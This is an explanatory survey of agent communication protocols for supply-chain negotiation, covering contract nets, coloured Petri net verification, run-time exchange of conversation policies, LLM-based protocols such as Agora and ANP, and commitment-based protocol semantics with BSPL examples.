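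Chen and colleagues describe several rounds of proposals and counter-proposals, but the table does not allow a proposal in reply to a proposal. If cell plant 03 offers 30 cells at 260, module plant 05 cannot answer with 250. It can reject the offer, after which the cell plant may only terminate or say nothing. The buyer would have to start again with a new call.

*Negotiating Agents for Supply Chain Management*, a follow-up paper by Chen, Peng and colleagues, largely fixes this. It adds a call for a modified proposal, which the module plant could use to ask cell plant 03 to change its bid. It also adds messages to withdraw an outstanding proposal and to acknowledge the withdrawal. A cell plant that has offered the same 30 cells to two buyers needs these two messages because it must withdraw one offer when the other buyer accepts. The paper has no new table of replies, so it doesn't specify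 what happens if an acceptance and a withdrawal cross in transit.

For auctions, Chen and colleagues add one more message type, bid. A bid always goes to the auctioneer. Its content is a price, and its in-reply-to field holds the auction's number. The protocol field names the kind of auction, by default an English auction, in which bidders raise the price until only one is left. The bid needs no other terms because the auctioneer has already announced what is for sale.

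Suppose cell plant 03 wants to auction some spare cells.

1. The cell plant sends the auctioneer an inform with the goods, the price it hopes for and the type of auction it prefers.
2. The auctioneer finds likely bidders through an information agent and sends them a cfp.
3. The bidders reply with bids, over several rounds if the auction calls for them.
4. The auctioneer sends the winner an accept-proposal and the losers a reject-proposal, and informs the cell plant of the result.

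A buyer can use the same procedure in reverse to auction a contract among suppliers.

### Coloured Petri nets

Chen and colleagues model the protocol as a coloured Petri net to check that a set of messages is sufficient. An ordinary Petri net is a diagram of *places*, usually drawn as circles, which represent conditions, and *transitions*, drawn as boxes, which represent events. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. *Tokens* in the places show which conditions currently hold. A transition can occur, or "fire", only when every place with an arrow to that transition holds at least one token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that the transition's outgoing arrows lead to.

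In a small example for cell plant 03, the transition "send a bid" has incoming arrows from two places, "calls received" and "free production slots". If two calls arrive and the plant has one free slot, the transition fires once, using up one call and the slot, and puts a token in "bids sent". The second call waits until another slot comes free. Many conversations can run through the same net at once, and it still allocates the shared resource correctly without a separate state for every combination of conversations.

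Tokens in an ordinary Petri net are all alike, so a net with ten buyers might need ten copies of every place. In a *coloured* Petri net, each token carries data, and its "colour" is the type of that data. A message token could hold a sender, a receiver, a performative and a price. Transitions can also have guards, which are true-or-false tests on the data, such as whether the price is below 280. Cost, Labrou and Finin (2000), in *Coordinating Agents using Agent Communication Languages Conversations*, point out that coloured nets are formally equivalent to ordinary ones. In practice, though, the ordinary net for a realistic negotiation would be too large to draw.

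### One round of bargaining

In Chen and colleagues' net, the buyer has three places, Inactive, Waiting and Thinking, and the seller has only Inactive and Thinking. Another place, Sent, holds messages in transit between the agents. The table traces a call from module plant 05 to cell plant 03.

| Transition that fires | Module plant 05 | Messages in Sent | Cell plant 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Inactive | none | Inactive |
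| buyer sends the call | Waiting | cfp | Inactive |
| seller receives the call | Waiting | none | Thinking |
| seller sends its bid | Waiting | proposal | Inactive |
| buyer receives the bid | Thinking | none | Inactive |

The buyer now decides whether to reply. If it does, the cycle starts again; otherwise, both agents return to where they started.

Suppose cell plant 03 reads the call and ignores it, as the protocol allows. Its token returns from Thinking to Inactive, and no message enters Sent. The module plant is still in Waiting, and without a timer it would stay there. After a set delay, the timer produces a token that lets an exception transition fire. The module plant then moves to Thinking with a note of the failure and can turn to another supplier. Only the buyer has a timer, because the agent that opens the conversation is responsible for handling missing replies.

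The timer also leaves a problem with late bids, because the message tokens in this net carry no conversation identifier. Module plant 05 might therefore take a proposal that arrives after the timeout as the answer to a later call. Cost, Labrou and Finin show the remedy in a net for a simpler exchange, in which an agent registers its name with a directory. A separate place in that net stores the request's identifier, and the transition that receives the reply fires only if the reply has the same identifier. Firing removes the stored identifier, so the transition can't accept a second reply.

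### A buyer and two suppliers

Chen and colleagues also give an example of what the messages might contain. Company C needs a part, X, for production. Its planning system schedules supplier deliveries of 300, 240, 340, 260 and 360 in time periods 1 to 5 and 290, 340, 140, 370 and 390 in periods 15 to 19, with none in periods 6, 7, 20 and 21. C's agent sends a call for proposals to suppliers A and B, and each replies with a set of conditions instead of a single price.

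| Supplier | Lead time in weeks | Maximum quantity | Price per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to 4 | 600 | $3.05 |
| A | 5 to 10 | 1,500 | $3.00 |
| A | 11 or more | no limit | $2.95 |
| B | 2 to 3 | 500 | $2.95 |
| B | 4 to 8 | 1,600 | $2.90 |
| B | 9 or more | no limit | $2.85 |

C's agent arranges these conditions as a search tree that branches first by supplier and then by lead time. Each of the six leaves gives a maximum quantity and a price, and the agent searches the leaves for a combination that covers its schedule. B is cheaper at every lead time, so the agent needs A only when B cannot supply enough.

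Chen and colleagues end with the tree, but their numbers can also be used to work out how much of the demand the suppliers can meet. Five periods with demand followed by two without look like working days and a weekend, so the periods are probably days, although the suppliers quote lead times in weeks. If so, neither supplier can deliver in periods 1 to 5, since both need at least two weeks, and C must rely on stock or earlier orders. Periods 15 to 19 fall in the third week, when B can deliver 500 pieces and A 600. Together they can supply 1,100 of the 1,530 pieces needed, which covers the first three days and most of the fourth and leaves C 430 short.

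If the periods are weeks, the answer changes. B can supply any quantity at $2.85 by period 15, and the only pieces it cannot supply are the 300 due in period 1. The ontology would have to specify the unit of time, as well as the currency, which is missing from the LCD call.

Given days to work with, C can relax its own constraints by changing its production schedule, or ask a supplier to relax one of theirs. Postponing the missing 430 pieces until the fourth week would let B supply them at $2.90, 15 cents less than A charges for quick delivery. If C cannot wait, it has to make a counter-proposal, such as asking B to raise its limit of 500. The protocol's original table of replies does not include this message, although the paper's own example requires it.

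A conditional proposal saves time. In the LCD example, cell plant 03 bid one price and one capacity, so module plant 05 would have had to ask again to find out what a later delivery would cost. C already has its suppliers' terms for different lead times and can compare combinations by itself. But the suppliers have to show C how their prices and capacity change with lead time, which a cautious seller might prefer to reveal one offer at a time. Chen and colleagues leave open when an agent should relax its constraints, and whether a whole network of such agents would ever settle on a set of deals.

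### What a model can verify

The main argument for this formality is that a designer can test a conversation before any agents use it. A program starts from an initial arrangement of tokens, works out every arrangement that could follow, and links them in an *occurrence graph*. Cost and colleagues list five kinds of property to check with this graph, which the table presents as questions about a purchase.

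| Property | A question it could answer about a purchase |
|---|---|
| Reachability | Can the two agents get from a call for proposals to an accepted deal? |
| Boundedness | Can the buyer ever hold more than one accepted offer for the same order? |
| Home | Can both agents get back to Inactive from any point? |
| Liveness | Is there a point at which nothing more can happen? |
| Fairness | Can one supplier's messages be passed over again and again? |

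The ignored call is a good test of liveness. Without the timer, the occurrence graph would contain an arrangement with the buyer in Waiting, the seller in Inactive, no message in Sent and no arrow leading out. The analyst would see the fault without having to think of a silent supplier beforehand. A properly finished conversation is also a dead end, so someone still has to distinguish finished conversations from faults. Cost and colleagues consider liveness more important for whole systems of agents, which should keep running, than for a single conversation.

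The tools of the time could handle graphs of 20,000 to 200,000 arrangements, which was plenty for checking the order of messages but not much of their content. If a supplier may offer any quantity up to 600 at any whole-cent price from $2.85 to $3.05, it has 12,600 possible proposals, and two such suppliers have almost 159 million combinations between them. Chen and colleagues' net treats the terms of an offer as uninterpreted text, so checking it can show that every call can lead to an answer, but not that the answer makes commercial sense.

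Their diagram also omits, for simplicity, the limits on which type of message may follow which, so it would not have exposed the missing counter-proposal. Chen and colleagues describe the verification as still in progress and report no faults found by a check, so their case for formal models rests on what such checks could find.

A correct model is also of little use if the agent's code departs from it. Jackal, a Java package for sending and receiving KQML messages, reduces this risk by running conversation models directly to manage the conversations of the program it is added to. Its developers made it for a project on the flow of information in manufacturing, and Chen and colleagues were building their supply chain prototype with it. Jackal first used state machines, which its developers had extended with features such as a small memory. No tool could verify these extensions because they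 lay outside the formal model, and this was one reason for the move to Petri nets. MALLET, a language for describing teamwork, applies a similar idea by writing down a team's roles and shared plans, but it suits a buyer and a seller less well because it is meant for agents with a common goal.

### The cost of a shared model

A conversation model works only if both companies have the same one before they start. FIPA's contract net is publicly named and described, but a model that one manufacturer designed for its own purchasing is unknown to everyone else. A cell plant with ten customers might have to support ten models and update its software whenever one changed. Cost, Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent could fetch a missing model from its partner or from a server, but their language for doing so was still unfinished.

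Both companies are also limited to the moves that the designer foresaw. As in FIPA's contract net, a supplier has no message for asking a question about the order before it bids. Cost and colleagues accept this limit and recommend such conversations, which they call scripted, for tasks that a designer can describe as a set of possible message sequences.

Software support for these models was limited for a long time. Lillis and Collier noted that agent toolkits usually supported KQML or FIPA messages, but built-in support for interaction protocols was less common and often left to the programmer. Their system checks whether each message fits a conversation already under way, and then whether it could start a new one under one of the system's protocols. If neither is true, it reports the message to the agent as unmatched. If a supplier follows a model that the buyer's system lacks, many of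 the supplier's messages will be unmatched.

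## Agents that take on new conversation rules from their trading partners

When a supplier's messages fit none of the buyer's conversation models, the buyer's programmers can add the missing model by hand. This takes time, and they must repeat it whenever another supplier works differently. Some researchers conclude that no fixed set of conversations will serve a supply chain for long, and that an agent should be able to get new conversation rules from its trading partner while running and trade under them without a programmer's help. Ahn and colleagues proposed such a system for supply chains in 2003, and designers of agents built on language models have since returned to the idea.

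### How transactions change

Ahn and colleagues observe that suppliers, customers and products change frequently, while companies' information systems are slow and expensive to adapt. Some changes, however, don't require new conversation rules. If a new cell plant joins the directory and bids in the usual way, module plant 05 only has to add it to the receivers of its next call. Ahn and Lee designed their LCD system for such changes, which it handles by choosing new suppliers under the same iterated contract net.

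The harder changes add steps to the conversation. The table applies several kinds of change to module plant 05, with invented examples.

| Change | Example | What FIPA's contract net provides |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier, usual steps | another cell plant joins the directory | all the messages needed |
| New product | a curved cell that the buyer must test before ordering | no step for sending or approving a sample |
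| New step before the quote | the supplier wants a deposit first | only propose, refuse and not-understood |
| New step after the deal | the buyer inspects the cells before paying | a report from the supplier that the work is done, but no reply from the buyer |
| Mid-contract revision | the buyer needs 50 cells instead of 30 | a way to cancel, but none to amend |
| New way of trading | the supplier starts to auction its spare cells | nothing, since an auction is a different protocol |

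Some of these changes are deliberate. Lee, Mihailescu and Shepherdson, in *A Conversational Component-Based Open Multi-agent Architecture for Flexible Information Trading*, consider companies that sell information and try to stand out by offering new kinds of interaction. Standard languages and protocols make this hard, because sellers that follow them all deal with customers in the same way. A cell plant that offered free samples or let buyers change an order late would have the same problem. If Lee and his colleagues are right, a standards body can't solve this by publishing more protocols, since some sellers will always want to do something that the standard doesn't yet include.

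### A deposit before the quote

In this hypothetical exchange, cell plant 11 is a newcomer that makes cells to order. Its engineers must study each request before they can name a price, so the plant asks for a deposit of 500 first. Module plant 05's agent knows only the contract net.

1. Module plant 05 sends cell plant 11 a cfp for cells priced below 280, with noon on Friday as the deadline for bids.
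2. Cell plant 11 replies with a request that the module plant pay a deposit of 500. It repeats the conversation-id correctly.
3. The module plant's agent is waiting for a propose, a refuse or a not-understood. The request is none of these, so the agent answers not-understood and gives "unexpected message" as the reason.
4. Cell plant 11's agent has no other way to begin, so it sends the request again and gets the same answer.
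5. At noon on Friday, the module plant's agent chooses among the bids it has. If cell plant 11 now gives up on the deposit and sends a bid, the agent rejects it for lateness.

Both agents are working correctly. The module plant's agent may well handle requests in other conversations, and the company has software for paying suppliers, but the agent's rules give it no way to use either at this point in a purchase.

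Cell plant 11 could fit the deposit into the messages it is allowed to send. It could refuse and give the missing deposit as its reason, but the buyer's program might not be able to interpret that reason. It could make the deposit a condition in a propose message, but that message needs a price, and the plant has no price until its engineers have done their work. It could also offer to sell the study for 500, but module plant 05 has not called for bids on a study.

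Bonzon (2002) points to a more general weakness in FIPA's protocols, that a running protocol cannot call another. He compares them to computer programs written before programmers learned to divide code into procedures. With nested conversations like COOL's, the module plant's agent could run an ordinary payment protocol in the middle of the contract net. The agent would still need to learn that this supplier wants payment at this point, and perhaps why.

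### Rules that arrive as data

Ahn, Lee and Park's alternative to reprogramming the agent has three parts, which the abstract of their 2003 paper sets out.

The first is an interpretable conversation policy model, in which the agent reads the rules as data and follows them as it runs, much as a web browser displays a page it has never seen before. Barbuceanu and Fox's state machines and the Petri nets in Jackal already separated the rules from the rest of the program to some extent, but a company's own programmers normally supplied those rules. Ahn and colleagues want the agent to be able to use rules from another company.

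The second part is a procedure for exchanging new policies. Ahn, Lee and colleagues presented an earlier form of it at a workshop on open agent systems, in *Handshaking Mechanism for Conversation Policy Agreements in Dynamic Agent Environment* (2002). In what they call a handshake, agents exchange a new policy and agree to it at run time, and the receiving agent isn't meant to adopt whatever it is sent. *A Multi-Agent Platform Capable of Handling Ad Hoc Conversation Policies* (2004) calls the same kind of exchange a "meta conversation procedure", meaning a conversation about which conversation to have.

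The third part is a mechanism for carrying out real transactions under the newly acquired policy. In the workshop version, the agent uses FIPA's definitions of message types to interpret an unfamiliar policy. This is a sensible choice, since a new policy can then be a new sequence of message types that the agent already recognises. Module plant 05's agent, for example, would recognise each type of message in cell plant 11's policy even though the sequence was new to it.

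With these parts, the stalled purchase could continue after step 2. Cell plant 11 would offer its deposit policy, the module plant's agent would read it and agree, and the two would restart under the new rules. The module plant would then be ready to receive a payment request, pay, and wait for the bid.

Ahn and colleagues illustrate the approach with a supply chain for personal computers, running on a prototype agent platform. Computers are a good example because their makers buy most of the parts from suppliers and replace their models often. The researchers conclude that supply chains can form more robustly when agents adapt in this way, but the prototype supports only the narrower claim that agents can exchange and use policies. It can't show how much a computer maker would save, because that depends on how often its partners change their procedures.

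Lee, Mihailescu and Shepherdson use "conversational components", self-contained pieces of program that fit into a larger one, as the main tool for interaction between agents. With a suitable component, a buyer's agent can deal with a seller whose language or protocol it doesn't know. Unlike a policy, a component could also handle an unfamiliar message format. But if the component comes from the seller, the buyer has to run a trading partner's code, which is harder to inspect than a list of steps.

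In *Developing a conversation support system for supply chain collaboration*, Yoon, Lee and Kim also use conversation policies, but design them for several companies at once. Web services, a standard way for programs to use each other's functions over the internet, already let companies access their partners' systems on any platform. Yoon and colleagues found that companies still lacked a method for coordinating changes to production schedules and orders, so they wrote their policies to provide one. Their work therefore concerns the later rows of the table above, where the parties need to revise an existing deal.

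### What the new rules have to contain

An agent that receives a policy needs much more than a diagram of messages. Purvis, Cranefield and colleagues (2002), in *Multi-Agent System Interaction Protocols in a Dynamically Changing Environment*, describe one way to package a policy. They draw a separate coloured Petri net for each role in a conversation, write the nets in XML, a common text format for structured data, and send them as the content of an ordinary FIPA inform or propose message. A new agent can take part as soon as it loads the net for its role.

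Purvis and colleagues use a restaurant analogy to explain the purpose of sharing conversation rules. A diner who knows that the menu comes first and the bill last does not have to consider everything a waiter might say. A traveller abroad who doesn't know the local custom has to work out each step with a dictionary, which is slow. Similarly, an agent could use an ontology to reason its way through an unfamiliar exchange, but they think this would often take too long in practice and that sending the agent the conversation rules is quicker.

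The main example is an emergency in a national park. A guide's agent needs outside help, such as climbers or a helicopter, and asks a ranger's agent to recruit it. The message contains both the request and the protocol that the recruits should use. Companies can also receive rules through an intermediary. A trading house that finds cell plants for module plant 05 could pass on the buyer's purchasing rules with the invitation to bid.

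De Silva, Winikoff and Liu (2014), in *Extending Agents by Transmitting Protocols in Open Systems*, first presented at a workshop in 2003, add the steps that an agent carries out privately. Message diagrams leave these out, and two companies might fill the gaps differently. De Silva and colleagues' nets therefore contain four kinds of label. *Recv* marks a message to receive, *Send* marks a message to send, *Action* names a function to run or a piece of data to read or change, and *Pred* states a condition that must be true before the agent goes on. In this notation, the buyer's side of cell plant 11's policy might look as follows.

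| Step | Label | What the buyer's agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recv | receives a request for a deposit of 500 |
| 2 | Pred | checks that it still wants a quote |
| 3 | Action | pays the deposit |
| 4 | Send | informs the supplier that it has paid |
| 5 | Recv | receives a propose with a price and a capacity |
| 6 | Action | evaluates the bid |
| 7 | Send | accepts or rejects the proposal |

De Silva and colleagues assume that the two companies already share a message standard, a way of writing content and an ontology in which the agents can look up functions such as "pay". They also assume that every agent knows a simple request-and-reply protocol, which it needs to ask for new ones. A newcomer does not have to know each customer's protocol beforehand, but it still needs a shared vocabulary, which was already the weakest part of the FIPA standards.

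### Agents that write their own protocols

Language models remove some of these requirements because they can read rules in plain English. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, a system built on this ability. The central part of Agora is the protocol document, which describes one type of exchange in enough detail for an agent to follow it without further help. Messages refer to the document by a short code computed from its text, so both agents can tell that they are using the same version.

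Agora's agents use ordinary language for rare exchanges and standard protocols for the most common ones. When another kind of exchange keeps coming up, they agree on a protocol document for it, and a language model writes a small conventional program, called a routine, to handle later messages. Other agents can reuse the document, so a cell plant with ten customers might need only one deposit protocol.

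The savings come from the routines, because running a small program costs far less than having a language model read and write every message. Marro and colleagues found that a network of 100 agents cost about one fifth as much to run with Agora as it did when the agents talked only in natural language. This doesn't show that Agora is cheaper than a fixed protocol written by hand. The comparison also covers only the cost of processing messages, which matters less to a manufacturer than the price of its cells.

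How much Agora saves also depends on how often an exchange is repeated. If cell plant 11 sells to module plant 05 twice a year, agreeing on a document and writing the routine may take more work than they ever save, and the two agents might as well discuss the deposit in ordinary language. Agora is likely to save the least on the unusual steps that motivated Ahn and colleagues.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a community project that Gaowei Chang started in 2024, has a separate layer for choosing a protocol. Before two agents do business, one proposes a protocol, and the other can accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Once they agree, each agent loads or generates the code it needs. This closely resembles the meta conversation procedure of 2004, except that the agents can now discuss the rules in natural language and write the code themselves.

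Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Internet of Agents*, a survey of how large numbers of agents could connect, report that most existing agent protocols are hard-coded and do not capture how collaboration changes from task to task in practice. Ahn and colleagues criticized the agent platforms of their day for much the same reason.

### Knowing the steps without knowing what they mean

A policy can require an agent to pay before it receives a quote without specifying what the payment is for. Suppose cell plant 11 then quotes 255 per cell for 30 cells, or 7,650. If the plant deducts the payment from the bill, this is cheaper than cell plant 03's price of 260 per cell. If the payment is a fee for the engineers' work, the total is 8,150, or about 272 per cell, and cell plant 03 is the better choice. The order of messages is the same in both cases, and would also be the same if the plant returned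 the payment only to buyers who turned the quote down.

In *Achieving Common Interaction Protocols in Open Agent Environments*, Paurobally and Cunningham show that two agents using the same protocol can disagree about whether they have reached an agreement. Many published protocols leave some states undefined. One agent may treat an undefined state as an agreement and send its payment, while the other treats it as no agreement and keeps the goods. Paurobally and Cunningham found gaps even in FIPA's diagram for the English auction, which has no ending for when the auctioneer rejects every bid. A policy that one supplier writes for one product will probably have more such gaps than a published standard that many people have read.

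Lost messages cause similar trouble. If cell plant 11 never receives the notice that module plant 05 has paid, it waits for the money while module plant 05 waits for a quote. Paurobally and Cunningham propose a lower-level protocol in which an agent repeats its message until it gets an acknowledgement, so that both sides agree on where the conversation stands before they move to the next step.

They also criticise the use of a separate Petri net for each role, because it leaves unclear how an agent can work out the whole protocol from its own part, or whether the parts are consistent. This is a fair objection to the package that Purvis and colleagues send to newcomers. Module plant 05 would see that it must pay, but not whether the seller's net has a step for returning the money. Sending all the nets would help, but the buyer's agent would have more to check.

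Moore (2000) argues in *On Conversation Policies and the Need for Exceptions* that trading partners can manage without knowing each other's conversation policies, although they can do more together if they know them. For a routine purchase, module plant 05 needs to know only which message is acceptable next. It needs to know more when payment comes before delivery.

Language models offer a better solution, since an agent that uses one can ask in plain words whether the deposit is refundable. But the protocols that connect such agents do little to make sure they ask. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, examined 18 of these protocols and found good support for delivering and structuring messages, but little for clarifying what a message means or verifying that both sides understand it the same way. Their example is an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A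 human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but a protocol can deliver the instruction intact without prompting anyone to ask. Developers fill this gap in their own prompts and code, so whether module plant 05's agent asks about the refund depends on who built it.

### Rules that favour the partner who wrote them

De Silva and colleagues start from the risk that a supplier that writes the conversation rules may write them to its own advantage. In their example, an agent looking for a laptop finds an auctioneer and asks for its bidding protocol. If the protocol requires a credit card number before the agent may bid, the agent should decline to use it.

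In the method of De Silva and colleagues, an agent inspects a protocol in several passes before using it. The agent first checks that the net is well formed and that all its functions exist, then looks for loops that would cause trouble and steps that would expose private information. A simple access list can specify which partners may read which data, but some data is private only until a certain point. A buyer is willing to pay if it wants the item and if delivery will follow. De Silva and colleagues write such conditions into a template for the action, separating what must already be true (the buyer wants the item) from what may happen later (the delivery). A protocol that includes the payment without these conditions is unsafe.

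An agent can still use a protocol that contains an unsafe step if a safe route leads to its goal. Suppose cell plant 11's policy lets the buyer pay the deposit either by bank transfer or by handing over the login to its bank account. The agent marks the step that reveals the login as unsafe, along with any step that leads unavoidably to it. It can still pay by transfer, so it can accept the policy and keep to that branch. If the login were the only way to pay, every route to a quote would be blocked and the agent would reject the policy.

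Some risks appear only while the conversation is running, because delivery depends on a message that may never come. De Silva and colleagues have the buyer's agent ask for a guarantee just before paying. The seller's agent checks its own copy of the protocol to see whether it can send what the buyer needs, and if it can't give the guarantee, the buyer's agent ends the conversation. They call this a partial solution. The guarantee confirms that the seller's rules include a step for sending the quote, but it doesn't return the deposit if the seller takes the money and sends nothing.

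These checks protect a buyer against leaks and missing steps better than against bad terms. Cell plant 11's policy might let the plant withdraw its bid after the buyer has accepted it, but give the buyer no such right. It might also require the buyer to state the most it will pay before the plant quotes. The privacy check would catch the demand for a maximum price if the buyer's programmers had listed that figure as private. It would not catch the one-sided right of withdrawal, which reveals nothing and involves no payment.

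A buyer can defend itself by keeping its own standing rules. Phillips, in *The Role of Conversation Policy in Carrying Out Agent Conversations*, proposes that an agent combine a typical conversation structure with a separately established policy that applies across many activities and shapes what the agent does in each. Module plant 05 could accept a conversation structure from any supplier but always apply its own policy of paying no deposit above 300 without a manager's approval. A supplier's rules could then add steps to a purchase without loosening the buyer's limits.

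Greaves and colleagues propose governing conversations with sets of small, single-purpose policies instead of complete diagrams, which suits a buyer with standing rules. Cell plant 11 could send only the constraint that the buyer pays a deposit before the plant bids, and the buyer's agent could compare it with its own constraints one by one. If the plant sent a whole new diagram, the agent would have to find the one unfamiliar step among a dozen ordinary ones.

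Paurobally and Cunningham suggest that, as a further safeguard, agents choose protocols from public libraries whose providers supply proofs that the protocols behave properly. A neutral provider has less reason than a supplier to write rules that favour one side, and ratings from earlier users could show which protocols cause disputes. Paurobally and Cunningham admit that a user may lack the expertise to check a proof and so have to trust the provider. A library also brings back some of the delay that direct exchange was supposed to remove, since somebody has to write, prove and publish the deposit protocol before cell plant 11 can use it.

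A buyer's agent that uses a language model can object to a clause in the supplier's proposed conversation rules and suggest another, as the Agent Network Protocol allows. The supplier can then seek an advantage by bargaining over the rules as well as the price, and a company with a weaker model or less patience may end up worse off on both. Because the buyer's model reads the supplier's document, the supplier could also word it to steer the model's later decisions.

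### Demonstrations and measured gains

The case for adaptive agents in supply chains rests mainly on demonstrations. Ahn and his co-authors built prototypes in 2002 and 2003, and the 2004 platform was also a prototype. De Silva and colleagues describe their work as "mostly theoretical" and left combining their algorithms into a working system for later. Agora's measured saving is in the running cost of agents that would otherwise have talked in natural language. None of this shows whether a manufacturer with adaptive agents would lose fewer deals or pay less for its parts than a competitor with fixed rules.

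A test in a real supply chain would have to count how often a partner's new step stops a purchase, and what it costs to have a programmer deal with it. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer needs ten days to add a new conversation model by hand and two days to check a policy received from a partner, and that the system for exchanging policies takes 100 days to build. Each new policy then saves eight days, so the thirteenth makes up for the time spent building the system. A manufacturer that meets one new procedure a year would do better to have its programmer keep adding models by hand, while one that meets ten would make up the time in the second year.

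The module plant gains nothing from an agent that can read new policies unless its suppliers' agents can send them in a form the plant's agent understands. A supplier has little reason to prepare these policies until enough of its customers can read them.

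## Defining negotiation by commitments instead of message order

Module plant 05 could follow every step of cell plant 11's deposit policy and still not know whether it would get its 500 back. Munindar Singh, Amit Chopra and their colleagues think the designers should settle that question first. In their view, a message between companies means what it obliges each of them to do, and the order of messages matters only as far as those obligations require. They have developed this view since the late 1990s, starting with a criticism of how the message standards define meaning.

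### Beliefs that a trading partner cannot check

Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued in 1998 that agents cannot check whether others comply with a standard that defines messages by the sender's beliefs. FIPA defines an inform this way, so cell plant 03 would break the standard if it deliberately understated its capacity. To prove the breach, module plant 05 would need the cell plant's program and data, which the cell plant has good reason to keep private.

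Even reading an agent's program might not show whether the agent complies with a standard that refers to its beliefs. Singh gives the example of checking whether an agent believes that it is raining. An inspector could look for the word "raining" in a data structure called "beliefs", but most practical agents have no such structure, and two agents with identical ones may still behave differently. The inspector would have to rely on the designer, who could claim compliance by adding a comment that the program is correct. Singh considers a standard useless if nobody can test compliance with it, because when a deal fails the companies can't work out whose agent was at fault.

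FIPA's definitions also obstruct ordinary bargaining. Suppose the two plants have settled on 260 and the cell plant's agent wants to close the deal by repeating the price. The definitions do not allow it to send an inform message, because it believes the buyer already knows the price.

Singh prefers to define messages by public convention. Under such a convention, a bidder at Sotheby's owes the price of a winning bid even if he never intended to pay. Likewise, anyone who has the messages can check, without seeing an agent's code, whether it kept its promises.

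In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011) report that all nine of them, including Singh, agreed that the meaning of messages between independent agents must rest on social concepts and that FIPA's definitions do not suit such agents. They disagreed about much else, including whether promises are enough.

### The life of a commitment

Written formally, a commitment has four parts.

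```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)
```

The debtor makes the promise and the creditor receives it. On this view, cell plant 03's bid of 30 cells at 260 each makes the plant the debtor of a promise to supply 30 cells for 7,800.

```
C(cell plant 03, module plant 05, 7,800 paid, 30 cells delivered)
```

*Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) sets out what agents can do to a commitment. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with deadlines. The table combines the two.

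| Event | What brings it about | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| created | the debtor makes the promise | cell plant 03 sends its bid |
| detached | the condition comes true, so the debtor now owes the result outright | module plant 05 pays 7,800 |
| discharged | the result comes true | the 30 cells arrive |
| expired | the deadline for the condition passes | the module plant has not paid in time |
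| violated | the condition came true, but the deadline for the result passes | the module plant has paid and has no cells |
| cancelled | the debtor withdraws the promise | the cell plant backs out, usually with a new promise as compensation |
| released | the creditor lets the debtor off | the module plant no longer wants the cells |

Agents can also transfer commitments. The cell plant can delegate its promise to cell plant 02, which then owes the cells, and the module plant can assign its claim to another module plant. In Yolum and Singh's formula for delegation, the original debtor delegates on its own and is then no longer committed. A buyer that distrusts cell plant 02's products would want a say in the delegation, so a real contract would need an extra rule.

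Commitments can refer to each other. In *Azorus*, the seller's offer also creates a promise to refund the buyer if the seller violates its promise to deliver. Suppose the module plant has five days to pay, the cell plant has five days after payment to deliver, and any refund is due within two days after the delivery deadline. If the module plant pays on day 3 and no cells have arrived by day 8, the cell plant has broken its promise to deliver and has until day 10 to return the 7,800.

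The three possible meanings of cell plant 11's deposit can also be expressed as different commitments. If the plant deducts the deposit from the bill of 7,650, it promises to deliver once the buyer has paid a further 7,150. If the deposit is a fee, the plant promises a quote in return for the 500 and charges the full 7,650 for the cells. If the deposit is refundable, the plant promises to return it if the buyer rejects the quote. The module plant's agent could compare these commitments before paying anything.

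### Paying first or delivering first

Cell plant 03's bid binds only the cell plant. When module plant 05 accepts, it promises in return to pay 7,800 if the 30 cells arrive. The table shows how both commitments develop in two versions of the purchase.

| After this step | Seller's commitment | Buyer's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| bid | created | none yet |
| acceptance | created | created |
| paying first: payment | detached | discharged |
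| paying first: delivery | discharged | discharged |
| delivering first: delivery | discharged | detached |
| delivering first: payment | discharged | discharged |

Both versions are legal because they end with both promises kept, and the designer did not have to list either sequence. Yolum and Singh consider an exchange complete when nobody has an unconditional promise outstanding. If this exchange stops after the payment, the cell plant still owes 30 cells, and the messages show that it is at fault.

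The buyer's acceptance matters when the seller delivers first. Suppose cell plant 03 ships its cells before it hears from the buyer. Under Yolum and Singh's rules, delivery ends the seller's commitment, but the buyer owes nothing because it hasn't made a promise. The plant may ship early, as software firms do with trial versions, but at its own risk.

In *Commitment Machines*, Yolum and Singh use the example of NetBill, a protocol for buying goods over the internet in a fixed series of steps. Once they had defined the steps as commitments, a merchant could also send a quote that nobody had requested, and a customer in a hurry could accept before hearing the price. Yolum and Singh call the result a systematically enhanced version of the original protocol. Agents that cannot reason with logical rules can still use the protocol, because a program can turn the commitments into a finite-state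 machine of the kind that COOL uses.

### Messages that depend on what the sender knows

Commitments alone don't prevent senseless exchanges, such as a refund for a payment that nobody made. Agents also need to know which messages are possible at a given moment. *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Singh, 2011) proposes a way to work this out without listing message sequences. A specification in its language, BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language), is called an *information protocol* and lists messages and the pieces of information, or parameters, that each one carries. The following protocol covers the LCD purchase, with B for the buyer and S for the seller.

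```
Cell-Purchase {
  roles B, S
  parameters out ID key, out item, out price,
             out order, out delivered, out paid

  S -> B: offer   [out ID key, out item, out price]
  B -> S: accept  [in ID key, in item, in price, out order]
  S -> B: deliver [in ID key, in item, in order, out delivered]
  B -> S: pay     [in ID key, in price, in order, out paid]
}
```

In a message, "in" marks information the sender must already have, and "out" marks information the sender must not yet have and supplies by sending the message. An agent may send any message that meets both conditions, and it may receive messages in any order.

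Cell plant 03 can make an offer at any time, because an offer requires no earlier information. The offer gives module plant 05 the ID, item and price, so the module plant can accept, and its acceptance supplies an order number. The module plant then has all the information it needs to send payment. The cell plant can deliver as soon as it learns the order number. Payment and delivery don't need information from each other, so they can happen in either order or cross in transit. This gives twelve possible sequences of sending and receiving. In some of them the payment arrives before the acceptance, and the cell plant can still deliver because the payment message also carries the order number.

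To make the buyer pay first, a designer adds "in paid" to the deliver message, so the seller can't deliver until it has received the payment. To allow a rejection, the designer adds a reject message and gives accept and reject a shared "out" parameter, such as decision. A parameter can take only one value in a purchase, so the buyer can't send both messages. The designer must also make a rejected purchase count as complete, since nobody will deliver or pay.

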